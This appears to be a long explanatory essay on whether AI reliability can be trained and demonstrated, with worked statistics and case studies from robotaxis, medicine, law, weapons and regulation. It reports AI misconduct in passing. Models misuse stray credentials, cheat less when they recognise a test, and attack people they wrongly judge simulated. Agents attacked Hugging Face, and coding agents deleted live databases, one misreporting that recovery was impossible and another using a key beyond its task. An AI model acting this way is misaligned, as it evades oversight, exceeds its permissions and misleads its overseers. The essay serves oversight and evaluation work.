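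The result is weaker as evidence that training has made the model dependable. At a rate of 3.1%, an agent that came across stray credentials once a day would still misuse them about 11 times a year, compared with about 142 times at 39%. The scenarios may also resemble cases Anthropic trained on, so the rate in other situations could be higher. Mythos 5.2 also identifies its situation as a possible test more often than other recent Claude models do, which makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

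### What careful training requires

Developers need to train models on the kinds of request that people actually make. Ouyang and colleagues compared InstructGPT with versions of GPT-3 that they had fine-tuned on two large public collections of language tasks, T0 and FLAN. On requests from OpenAI's customers, contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of a common baseline 73% of the time, compared with 27% for the T0 model and 30% for the FLAN model. Public collections favour tasks that are easy to grade, such as sorting texts into categories. Sorting tasks made up only 3.5% of the customers' requests, while 46% asked the model to write something.

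Agents also need practice in stopping when a task can't be done, which they never get if every training task is possible. Developers can include tasks with missing files, contradictory instructions or broken tools, and reward the agent for reporting the problem. They can also leave credentials in view that the agent is not supposed to use, provided the grader can detect whether it used them.

A model also needs to be tested again after each change, because training that fixes one problem can damage other abilities. InstructGPT lost some of GPT-3's skill at reading comprehension and translation until the researchers mixed more of the original text prediction into its training.

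The same thing happened four years later. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 compares the model with its predecessor, Opus 5. In long conversations, the newer model handled requests related to biological weapons better but did worse on surveillance and on campaigns to influence opinion. As an agent, it helped with legitimate security work more often than any other model in the comparison, but it also refused malicious requests least often. A company that upgraded for the better average performance would therefore need to repeat its own tests, especially on the rules that matter most to it.

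Developers should leave some of the failures they find out of the training data and use them for testing. Suppose a search turns up 200 ways to make an agent leak a customer's address. If the developers train on all 200 and the agent then resists all 200, it may have learned to protect addresses or merely to recognise those requests. If they train on only 150, testing the agent on the other 50 gives some indication of which it learned. But those 50 came from the same search, so they are probably much more like the 150 than like the failures nobody has found.

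### What would settle the question

Much of the evidence compares models, such as Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2, that differ in many ways at once. It would be more informative to train copies of one model with and without a particular method and then have outsiders test both. The outsiders would need to choose kinds of situations the developers had left out of training and run each test many times.

A training method might, for example, cut violations from 39% to 3% in situations like those in training. If violations also fall to about 3% in tests designed by outsiders, the training has taught the model something general, but if they fall only to 30%, the developers have mostly fixed the cases they knew about. The outsiders' tests need to be realistic enough that the model doesn't behave well merely because it recognises a test.

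The developers could then double the amount of training several times and see whether the failure rate in the outsiders' tests keeps falling or levels off. If the rate halves with each doubling, it would eventually reach almost any target, though each doubling would be more expensive than the last. But if it levels off at 1%, the method can't make a model dependable enough for uses that need 99.9% reliability, however much the developers spend.

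Whether training can produce dependable behaviour probably depends on the kind of failure. Not using other people's credentials is a simple rule that a model can apply in situations it has never seen, so violations may keep falling. The rate of invented facts may level off much sooner, because training can't easily teach a model to detect gaps in its own memory. Giving the model a reliable reference work to consult may reduce invented facts more than further training would.

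## Whether reliability can be shown before release

A system can be reliable without anyone being able to show that it is. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in ten million requests, and its developers test it on 1,000 requests and see no failures. A model that fails once in 2,000 requests would pass the same test about 60% of the time. The developers can't tell before release which of the two they have unless they test much more or have other evidence.

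### How many clean trials it takes

If a system fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance that it gets through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

The rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 3/n after n trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n.

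| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 470,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 4.7 billion |

A system also has to be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing. If the target is one failure in 1,000 trials and the system really fails once in 2,000, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 trials without a failure. For a 90% chance, it would have to fail no more than about once in 28,000 trials.

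The failure rate developers need to show depends on how much people use the system. At a million uses a day, a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 means ten failures a day. To keep the expected number below one a year, the rate would have to be under 1 in 365 million, and showing that would take about 1.1 billion trials without a failure.

### Why other industries analyse the design

Aviation engineers often quote a target of no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence would take 3 billion flight hours without a catastrophic failure, or about 340 years for a thousand aircraft flying continuously.

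In 1993, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical methods cannot establish that life-critical software is as reliable as it needs to be. They showed that extrapolating from the decline in new faults found during testing doesn't remove the need for excessive testing. They also considered having separate teams write several versions of a program, so that the other versions would outvote one version's mistake. This works only if the versions fail independently, and confirming independence at one failure per billion hours would take billions of hours.

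Others who study software reliability mostly agree. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, found that engineers can scientifically justify only relatively modest claims of reliability. Ladkin (2005) advised engineers to give up claims of ultra-low failure rates that they can't demonstrate. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, was more optimistic, showing that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

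Engineers therefore get much of their confidence from analysing the design. A flight-control program, for example, must finish each calculation in time. In *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, a contribution to an engineers' mailing list, Kästner (2015) preferred to choose predictable hardware and prove an upper limit on the running time, rather than run the program millions of times and record how often it is late. Such a proof covers every run, including untested ones.

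Analysis cannot yet show that a large language model will behave reliably, because the model's weights contain no readable rules to analyse. Developers therefore rely on tests far more than aircraft makers do, although tests are the weaker method for showing that a failure rate is very low.

### Self-driving cars

The fullest attempt to show statistically that a learned system is reliable comes from self-driving cars. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated that a self-driving fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher than the American rate of about 1.09 per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far. They concluded that developers could not show that the cars were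 safe by test driving alone before people started using them.

Ten years later, Waymo, which runs robotaxis, has driven almost that far. By the end of June 2026, it had covered over 270 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It publishes its crash rates beside an estimate of how many crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The last two columns here are calculated from Waymo's percentages and are approximate.

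| Type of crash | Reduction | Fewer crashes than the human benchmark | Expected with human drivers | Waymo's crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 95% | 55 | 58 | 3 |
| Airbag deployment | 82% | 357 | 435 | 78 |
| Any injury | 82% | 841 | 1,026 | 185 |

Three serious crashes is a small number, so chance could have made the result look better than it is. But even the 95% upper bound for a count of three, just under eight, is about 87% below the benchmark. The evidence on deaths is much weaker. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, average drivers would have caused about three deaths in 271 million miles, so even a fleet with no deaths would fall just short of their standard.

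Waymo compares its cars with human drivers on surface streets, excluding motorways, and counts crashes regardless of fault. An earlier analysis of 56.7 million miles divided crashes into 11 types. Waymo reported 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82% fewer that injured cyclists, and 96% fewer that injured someone at an intersection. The breakdown matters because a car that avoids other vehicles very well but often hits cyclists could still have a good average.

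Hawkins (2026) reports in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* that some safety advocates call Waymo's data incomplete. That is a fair concern about a company's own figures, but about 55 serious crashes would have to be missing for Waymo's rate to match the human rate. This seems unlikely, since the company reports crashes to federal authorities and, according to Quartz (2026), the research has been peer reviewed. Quartz also notes that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The record therefore offers very little evidence of how they would do on a snowy mountain road, and more miles of the same kind wouldn't change that.

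That restriction is also why the evidence is so good. The next mile in Phoenix is much like the last, so past miles are a fair sample of future ones. Serious crashes are hard to miss, and decades of human driving on the same streets provide a standard for comparison. Waymo could also start in a small area and expand as its record improved, because a single crash harms only a few people. Most of the evidence therefore came after release, from trips with paying passengers.

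### Why clean tests of a general model show less

Trials of a language model accumulate much faster than road miles because thousands of copies can run at once. If each trial takes an hour, 1,250 copies could complete 300,000 trials in ten days. Checking the results is harder because, at five minutes each, a person would need 25,000 hours, or about 14 years of full-time work. Developers can use another model as the checker, but then the measured reliability depends on which failures that model misses. If the checker catches only half of all failures, the upper bound on the failure rate after n trials with no detected failures rises from 3/n to 6/n.

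The rule of three also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Running 30 requests 100 times each provides 3,000 trials, but they mostly show how the model handles those 30 requests. A large test also shows little about situations it leaves out. Suppose a test omits a kind of task that makes up 1% of a model's real work, and the model fails on a tenth of those tasks. Its overall failure rate is then at least 1 in 1,000, even if it passed all 300,000 trials in the test.

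Evidence about one version of a model may not hold for the next. METR published evaluations of Anthropic's Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 within five months of each other. They tested capability in AI research rather than reliability, but they give an idea of how little time outside testers have. METR (2026) had access to Mythos 5.1 for ten business days. Its observations about Mythos 5.2 date from 23 September, almost seven weeks before it published them, and concern a snapshot that METR elsewhere calls "Model 3 Early". METR's tests of Mythos 5 were not hard enough to establish an upper limit on what the model could do.

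Waymo updates its software too, and its totals combine miles from different versions. This is reasonable if each update changes the driving only a little. The reduction in serious crashes was 92% at 170 million miles, 94% at 220 million and 95% at 271 million, though cumulative figures like these would be slow to reveal a bad update. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also argues, partly from experience with earlier models, that hidden, severe misalignment is unlikely in newer ones. But it lists as a limitation that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

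### Models that recognise a test

Language models may behave differently when they are being tested, because they can often tell that a request looks like a test, an ability called evaluation awareness. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, reported several ways in which models are becoming harder to oversee. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that developers cannot yet guarantee that their systems will always behave as intended. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

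A model can identify a possible test without changing its behaviour. In the worst case, though, good behaviour in a recognised test is no evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere. If a model then completes 3,000 trials without a failure but recognises 96% of them as tests, only the other 120 count, and the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 0.1% to 2.5%. Running more of the same tests would lower that bound very slowly.

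So it matters how often awareness of being tested changes what the model does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines how Anthropic tried to find out. Investigators with tools for reading a model's internal activity went through transcripts of its tests, and a judge scored how strongly the signs of test awareness were connected to the model's choices. The connection was strong in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that these figures don't show whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much. Without that information, nobody can correct the test results for the effect of awareness.

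*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) measured the effect directly in a small experiment. Models were given a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. In one of the two conditions, the task began with a line saying it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2, the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 but with stricter safeguards, cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rates were 57% and 53%.

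In this task, a developer whose tests were labeled as tests would have underestimated Fable 5.2's cheating about fivefold. The author calls the work very tentative, and it covers a single artificial task. The model may also have suspected a test without the extra line, in which case even the 34% could be too low. Still, the results are a reason not to compare the two versions by test scores alone. With the line, the older model appears to cheat nearly eight times as often as the newer one, but without it the difference is less than twofold.

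The same uncertainty affects the improvement in Anthropic's sandbox tests. After Mythos 5 acted against real people during an AISI exercise, AISI and Anthropic both found that newer models behaved better. They disagreed about whether the reason was better training or awareness of being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

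Models can also mistake reality for a test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran simulated versions of that exercise. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it acknowledged, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model appears to believe that nothing is real. That seems right, since an agent that wrongly believes this in real use and acts on it will do real damage.

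More realistic tests would help with both problems. Developers can replay requests from actual use, with the original files and tools. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI ran it in a simulation based on more than 54,000 of its staff's coding tasks. The model received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Because both models worked on the same realistic tasks, this is better evidence of improvement than most test scores. But the comparison does not give a failure rate, and it depends on what the flagging system can detect. AISI used an automated monitor to count cheating attempts in its own evaluations, and treated the counts as lower bounds because the monitor could miss some.

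### Estimating failures that are too rare to observe

Developers can learn more from a small sample if they know which kinds of requests lead to dangerous mistakes. Suppose a pharmacy's model makes such mistakes only on children's doses, which make up one request in 1,000. If the pharmacy tests 3,000 of these requests and sees no failures, the upper bound on the rate of dangerous mistakes is 1 in 1,000 for children's doses and 1 in a million for all requests. Random testing would take 3 million trials to establish the same overall bound. But the overall bound is unjustified if the model also makes dangerous mistakes on other requests, which the 3,000 trials could not reveal because they covered only children's doses.

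Another method forecasts harmful answers that may be too rare to appear in testing. A model that answers a request safely may still have had a small chance of answering harmfully, and researchers can estimate that chance without waiting for a harmful answer. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones and colleagues at Anthropic estimated it for a limited set of requests, then used the highest probabilities in that set to forecast the highest among a far larger number of requests.

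This forecast uses information that a simple count of failures leaves out. But it assumes that the worst cases continue the pattern of the near misses. An agent that behaves well until it has a live internet connection during a supposed simulation, as in the incidents Anthropic investigated, might show no sign of the problem in thousands of ordinary runs. The forecast also covers only the kinds of failure that the researchers thought to look for.

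Developers can check all these methods against the failures found after release. A developer that forecasts one serious failure per million uses and then finds 40 in the first million knows its method is wrong. If its forecasts were accurate over several releases, it would have much more reason to trust the next one.

### How developers decide

Companies have to decide on a release without a reliable estimate of how often the model will cause serious harm. They run many tests, compare the results with those of earlier models, and make a judgment. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes Anthropic's decisions about its risk thresholds as "ultimately a function of vibes", although he thinks most of them turn out well.

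Developers sometimes decide to limit or delay a release. In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to make its model Mythos Preview generally available because of the large increase in its capabilities, and gave it to a limited set of partners for defensive security work. In August, OpenAI slowed the release of Astra because it could not rule out that the model had "critical" hacking abilities (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). Acting on what tests can't rule out is the more cautious policy, like using the upper bound on a failure rate instead of the best estimate.

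Unreleased models can do harm too. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks to improve isolation and monitoring, and held back certain larger runs for longer. Anthropic meanwhile insisted that its safeguards were good enough for it not to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The two companies presumably had different evidence about their own models, but outsiders could not compare it.

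In the clearest case of a failed test stopping a release, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra at the end of September 2026, having planned to release it in October. Reuters reported that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, and that it showed more deception and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. So tests before release can be useful even if they can't establish a very low failure rate. A few dozen runs are enough to reveal a fault that occurs in a tenth of runs.

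Experts quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* welcomed the decision but did not want to rely on the company's word alone. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford called for independent oversight. He also warned that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem may not fix the cause, so OpenAI would need evidence that any improvement held beyond those tests. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield wanted governments to set enforceable rules and thought that slowing development was beside the point. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, but said OpenAI had not released enough information to judge how likely it was to cause harm. He added that testing agents individually doesn't always show how they will behave as a group.

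OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, about seven weeks after shelving GPT-6.1. A revised model that passes may be better, but it may also have passed partly by luck, and repeated attempts make that more likely. If a faulty model has a 20% chance of passing a set of tests, the chance that at least one of three equally faulty revisions passes is 49%. Tests held back until the final version would reduce this risk.

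In the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported on 24 November that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told Axios about models that were difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. The companies were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

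OpenAI answered that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that its responsibility starts in training, and that it may slow down or hold back even if that hurts its own interests. The Hugging Face attack supports Anthropic's point about internal use.

These employees may have seen evidence that no outsider has. But they spoke anonymously, and the report doesn't include failure rates or the share of staff who agree with them. It is therefore good evidence that informed people doubt whether the models are safe to release, but we can learn little from it about how often the models fail. The doubts still matter for the release decision, because a developer hasn't shown that a model is under control if its own staff can't agree that it is.

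The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that testing before release is still necessary but can't be the main means of control. It recommends an approach close to the one Waymo took, with more weight on releasing models in stages, monitoring them in use, handling incidents and regularly renewing permission to operate.

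Suppose a company expects a million uses a day and releases its system for only 1% of them at first. In 30 days it observes 300,000 uses. If none goes wrong, the rule of three supports a failure rate below 1 in 100,000. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, about 30 uses go wrong during the trial, compared with 3,000 in a month of full release. The trial also uses real requests, so it avoids many of the problems with artificial tests. But the company has to notice the failures, and the people affected have to be able to bear them, which rules out a trial where thirty failures could mean thirty fatal drug doses rather than thirty wrongly refused refunds.

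## How much reliability high-stakes uses require

No single success rate is good enough for every use. A company that lets an agent pay refunds and order machine parts has to decide, for each kind of action, whether a person should look at it first. Reviewing an action pays when

p × d × C > r

where p is the chance that the action is wrong, d is the share of errors that review catches, C is the cost of an error, and r is the cost of the review. Suppose that the agent is wrong 1% of the time, and that review catches 80% of errors and costs $5. If an error costs $50, review saves $0.40 on average and isn't worth doing. If an error costs $500,000, review saves $4,000.

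Solving for p shows that it makes sense to stop reviewing an agent's work once its error rate falls to r/(d × C).

| Cost of an error | Average saving from review at a 1% error rate | Error rate at which review stops paying |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | $0.40 | 1 in 8 |
| $625 | $5 | 1 in 100 |
| $50,000 | $400 | 1 in 8,000 |
| $500,000 | $4,000 | 1 in 80,000 |

An agent that makes one error in every 100 actions can act alone where an error costs $50. Where an error costs $500,000, its error rate would have to be 800 times lower, or one in 80,000 actions, before it could act alone.

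Even when review saves more than it costs, delegating the action to a model may not be worthwhile. In the $500,000 case, the errors that review misses still cost $1,000 per action on average. The company should delegate the action only if this loss plus the cost of review is less than what it would lose by having a person do the work.

### Where the rule fails

The rule uses averages, which can mislead when a single loss is too large to recover from. Suppose a firm with $1 million in reserves uses an agent that has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $10 million loss each time it acts. The average loss is $100 per action, and review that catches 80% of errors saves $80 of it. If the review costs $100 per action, it isn't worthwhile under the rule. But over 10,000 actions, the firm has about a 10% chance of going bankrupt without review and a 2% chance with it. Most owners would pay for the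 review. The same reasoning applies more strongly to deaths, because savings from other cases can't compensate for them.

The rule also fails when errors harm someone else. If an AI agent at a health insurer wrongly refuses to pay for a scan, the insurer may spend $50 handling the appeal, while the patient may lose months of treatment. An insurer that counts only its own losses would conclude that review isn't worth paying for.

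The error rate is often unknown. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that it is below 1 in 80,000 takes 240,000 independent trials without an error. The share of errors that reviewers catch is also uncertain, and it may fall as the agent improves, because people who rarely find a mistake tend to stop looking closely. Suppose an agent's error rate falls from 1% to 0.3%, but its reviewers now catch 20% of errors instead of 80%. The share of actions with an undetected error rises from 0.20% to 0.24%.

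### Medicine

Some recent studies of medical AI seem to contradict each other. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that coordinates language models to work out a diagnosis. An earlier version of the work, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), describes the benchmark, which turns 304 difficult case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into a series of decisions about which questions to ask, which tests to order, and when to settle on a diagnosis. A separate language model with access to the case file supplies the answers.

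MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of these cases, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark*. Physicians correctly diagnosed 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

The physicians worked alone, whereas a hospital would probably bring in specialists for such puzzling patients. Each of the journal's cases ends in a diagnosis, so they don't measure how often the system would diagnose a disease in someone who doesn't have one. No patient's treatment depended on the answers. Still, a gap of 47 percentage points is too large for these limitations to explain, at least for the skill the test measures.

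Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes an earlier study in *Science* by researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. They gave an OpenAI model the cases of patients whom the hospital's emergency department had already treated, and graded the diagnoses it made at three points between each patient's arrival and admission. The model did as well as the doctors, and often better.

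A week before Microsoft's study appeared, the University of Virginia reported much less flattering results in *Study Finds AI Still Falls Short on Safety* (UVA Research News, 2026). The article describes MedGuard, a set of 1,000 questions that test whether a model protects confidential records, copes with misspellings and everyday language, corrects a user who is wrong, resists manipulation, and treats similar patients alike. All 16 models in the study did worse on these questions than on ordinary questions of medical knowledge. On a sample of 200 questions, five medical professionals on average outscored four of the models.

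The models did worst when the researchers changed only a patient's race or ethnicity and asked again for a prediction of the risk of death or the cost of care. A model got credit only if its prediction stayed the same. The average score was 0.11 out of 1, and no model scored above 0.5.

This standard is demanding because a model fails if its answer changes even once. A model that keeps its prediction after 60% of single changes would keep it through four changes only 13% of the time. In the matching test on sex, a changed prediction isn't always a mistake, because doctors' risk calculators often take sex into account. But it is hard to think of a good reason for a hospital to accept predictions that shift this easily with a patient's race.

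The models in the study may also be fairly old. *Ensuring Safety and Trust* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2024), an early version of the study, tested 11 models, of which GPT-4 was the best, and found the same average of 0.11 on race. GPT-4 scored 0.84 on medical exam questions and 0.73 on MedGuard. Meditron, a model with extra training on medical text, scored only 0.52 and 0.25, so a hospital can't assume that a specialised model is the safer choice. Instructions to behave safely made almost no difference to the best models.

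The most direct evidence on the public's use of chatbots comes from a randomised trial at the University of Oxford. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems that might arise at home. Participants had to name possible conditions and choose what to do, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three chatbots, while a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

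| A relevant condition came up | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the model read the whole description | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| When the model talked to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| In the participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The control group had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming a relevant condition. The chatbots made no significant difference to whether participants chose the right course of action, and participants in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was. The models' own advice was part of the problem, because even with the whole description they chose the right course of action only 56% of the time.

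The table shows two places where information got lost. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message gave only part of the relevant information. When the chatbot did mention a relevant condition, participants often failed to include it in their answers. They had to pick it out from an average of 2.2 suggestions, only about a third of which were right. In one case, two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

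These results are compatible because the studies tested different parts of the job. Microsoft's system asked for facts and got accurate answers from a complete file. MedGuard's questions contained distractions and traps that a case file doesn't. In the Oxford study, untrained people decided what to tell the model and which of its suggestions to believe. A model can be very good at diagnosing a patient from the right facts and still do little for someone who doesn't know which facts matter.

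The models in the Oxford study are also old, and the participants weren't ill. Newer models may be better at asking the right follow-up questions, but higher scores on existing tests won't establish that they are. Bean and colleagues found that neither exam questions nor conversations with simulated patients predicted how real people would fare. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on exam questions about a topic on which the people using it scored below 20%.

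In the United States, the legal limits depend mainly on what a product is for and who uses it. A company that sells software for diagnosing or treating disease generally needs authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). For most AI devices, the company gets it by showing that the device is about as safe and effective as a product already on the market, so the FDA doesn't apply a single maximum error rate to all of them. Developers can also ask the agency to approve certain kinds of change in advance, which matters for software they keep retraining.

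A law from 2016 exempts some software that advises clinicians if they can independently review the basis for its recommendations. This safeguard depends on the quality of their review, which automation bias can weaken. Patients who ask a general-purpose chatbot about a headache have no clinician to check the answer.

### Software operations

Companies already let agents run commands on live systems, where one wrong command can do serious damage. In the best-known case, in July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a database with records on more than 1,200 executives, then wrongly told its user, the investor Jason Lemkin, that he could not restore them. Replit's chief executive apologised and announced that the company would separate its agents' development databases from live ones.

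A similar accident in April 2026 shows how a limit on access can fail. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms, reported that a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 had deleted his live database and its backups in nine seconds. By his account, the agent was working on a test system when it ran into a credentials problem. It found a key in an unrelated file and used it to delete what it took to be test data. Crane had created the key for managing web addresses, but the hosting company's software also allowed the key to be used to delete data. The company later recovered the data.

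We can't estimate how often agents delete databases from these two customers' accounts of unusual events, but the accounts show why companies shouldn't apply the cost rule to an agent's actions as a whole. Suppose an agent runs 2,000 commands a day, ten of which delete or overwrite something important. At $5 per review, checking every command costs $10,000 a day, while checking only those ten costs $50. However, those ten can be hard to recognise because a deletion can look like routine maintenance.

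No law sets an error rate for this kind of work. Companies set their own limits, such as read-only access, approval for destructive commands, and backups that the agent's credentials don't give it access to. Such backups lower C in the cost rule, so fewer commands need review.

### Invented citations in court

The best-known AI failure in law, citing cases that don't exist, is one that almost anyone could catch. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, lawyers submitted a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented, and the judge fined them $5,000. Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions that deal with AI-invented material. It contained about 500 cases in November 2025 and more than 1,200 by April 2026, roughly 800 of them from American courts.

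This count doesn't measure how reliable the models are. It leaves out fabrications that nobody noticed, and it grows when more people use AI or when judges become more suspicious. Many of the cases involve people without a lawyer. But its steady growth shows that publicity and fines have not stopped the problem.

A model that invents one citation in 100 will put at least one invented citation into about a quarter of briefs with 30 citations. Looking up all 30 takes perhaps an hour, and misleading a judge can cost a lawyer far more than an hour's pay, so there is no excuse for skipping the check. Checking whether a real decision supports the argument takes longer. Once lawyers learn to look up every case, the remaining errors may well be citations of real decisions that don't support the argument.

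Courts have mostly held lawyers responsible for whatever they sign rather than banning AI. A California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 in 2025 for a brief in which 21 of 23 quotations from one set of cases were made up. The same year, in *Johnson v. Dunn*, a federal judge in Alabama concluded that fines were not deterring lawyers and removed three lawyers from the case. The High Court in London has warned that offenders could face contempt proceedings or, in the worst cases, a police investigation.

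This approach doesn't specify how reliable the model must be. A lawyer may use a model that invents a tenth of its citations, as long as none of the invented ones reaches the court. That works because citations are easy to look up and lawyers who don't check them are penalized. A client who loses because the brief missed the best argument has much less protection, since the brief contains nothing false for anyone to find.

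### Weapons

All three problems with the cost rule arise when an AI system chooses whom to attack. The harm is irreversible, it can fall on civilians, and nobody knows the error rate in a real battle, where the enemy will deliberately create conditions the developers did not test.

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US Department of War use Claude in fully autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets with no human involved. Its chief executive wrote in a public letter, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, that "frontier AI systems are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons" (Amodei, 2026). He did not rule them out permanently. He wrote that they might prove critical for national defence, and that Anthropic had offered to help make the systems more reliable but the department had not accepted. He supported partially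 autonomous weapons like those in use in Ukraine. Anthropic also refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans, but mainly because it considered this undemocratic.

The Pentagon wanted to be able to use Anthropic's models "for any lawful purpose", according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026). Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department, accused Amodei of trying to control the US military personally. The dispute raises a serious question about who should decide when a weapon is reliable enough. Unlike a supplier, a government is accountable to voters for its choice of weapons. However, the supplier may know much better how its product fails.

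Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), citing the court's opinion, reports that the department designated Claude a supply chain risk on 3 March and three days later ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Anthropic sued, and on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Another federal judge had ruled against the government in August over a parallel designation, and that ruling remained in effect. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic asked the full appeals court in October to rehear the case.

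Both sides called Claude unreliable, but they meant different things. Amodei meant that it might attack the wrong people. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the court's majority accepted that Claude's built-in restrictions and the contract dispute could make it unreliable for military operations. A commander worries that the system might refuse to act when needed. Retraining Claude to accept every lawful order would address the department's concern but not Amodei's. The appeal was about the department's powers over its suppliers, so it didn't settle how accurate a weapon has to be.

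Amodei published no error rates, and none of this shows how today's models would compare with soldiers, who also kill civilians by mistake. His claim is plausible given how models behave in other unfamiliar conditions, but outsiders can't check it.

There is still no treaty specifically on autonomous weapons, but the general laws of war apply. They require attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians, but don't specify a maximum error rate for machines. The Science Diplomat reported that governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to start developing rules, after 13 years of discussion. Experts have two years to draft a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

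### Laws, insurers and lawsuits

The EU has gone furthest in making reliability a legal condition of use. Article 15 of its AI Act requires "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifetime. Developers must state a system's accuracy in its instructions for use and make it as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example with backups or a safe way to fail.

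Article 15 sets no numbers. "Appropriate" has to cover both a system that ranks job applicants and one that helps control a power grid, so the detail depends on technical standards. Partly because those standards were late, EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone the high-risk duties, which had been due to start that August. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

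A stated accuracy will help buyers only if it applies to the conditions in which they use the system. A vendor could truthfully have advertised that the Oxford chatbots identified a relevant condition 95% of the time. The duty to perform consistently may be more useful, because it covers variation in performance, which an average doesn't show.

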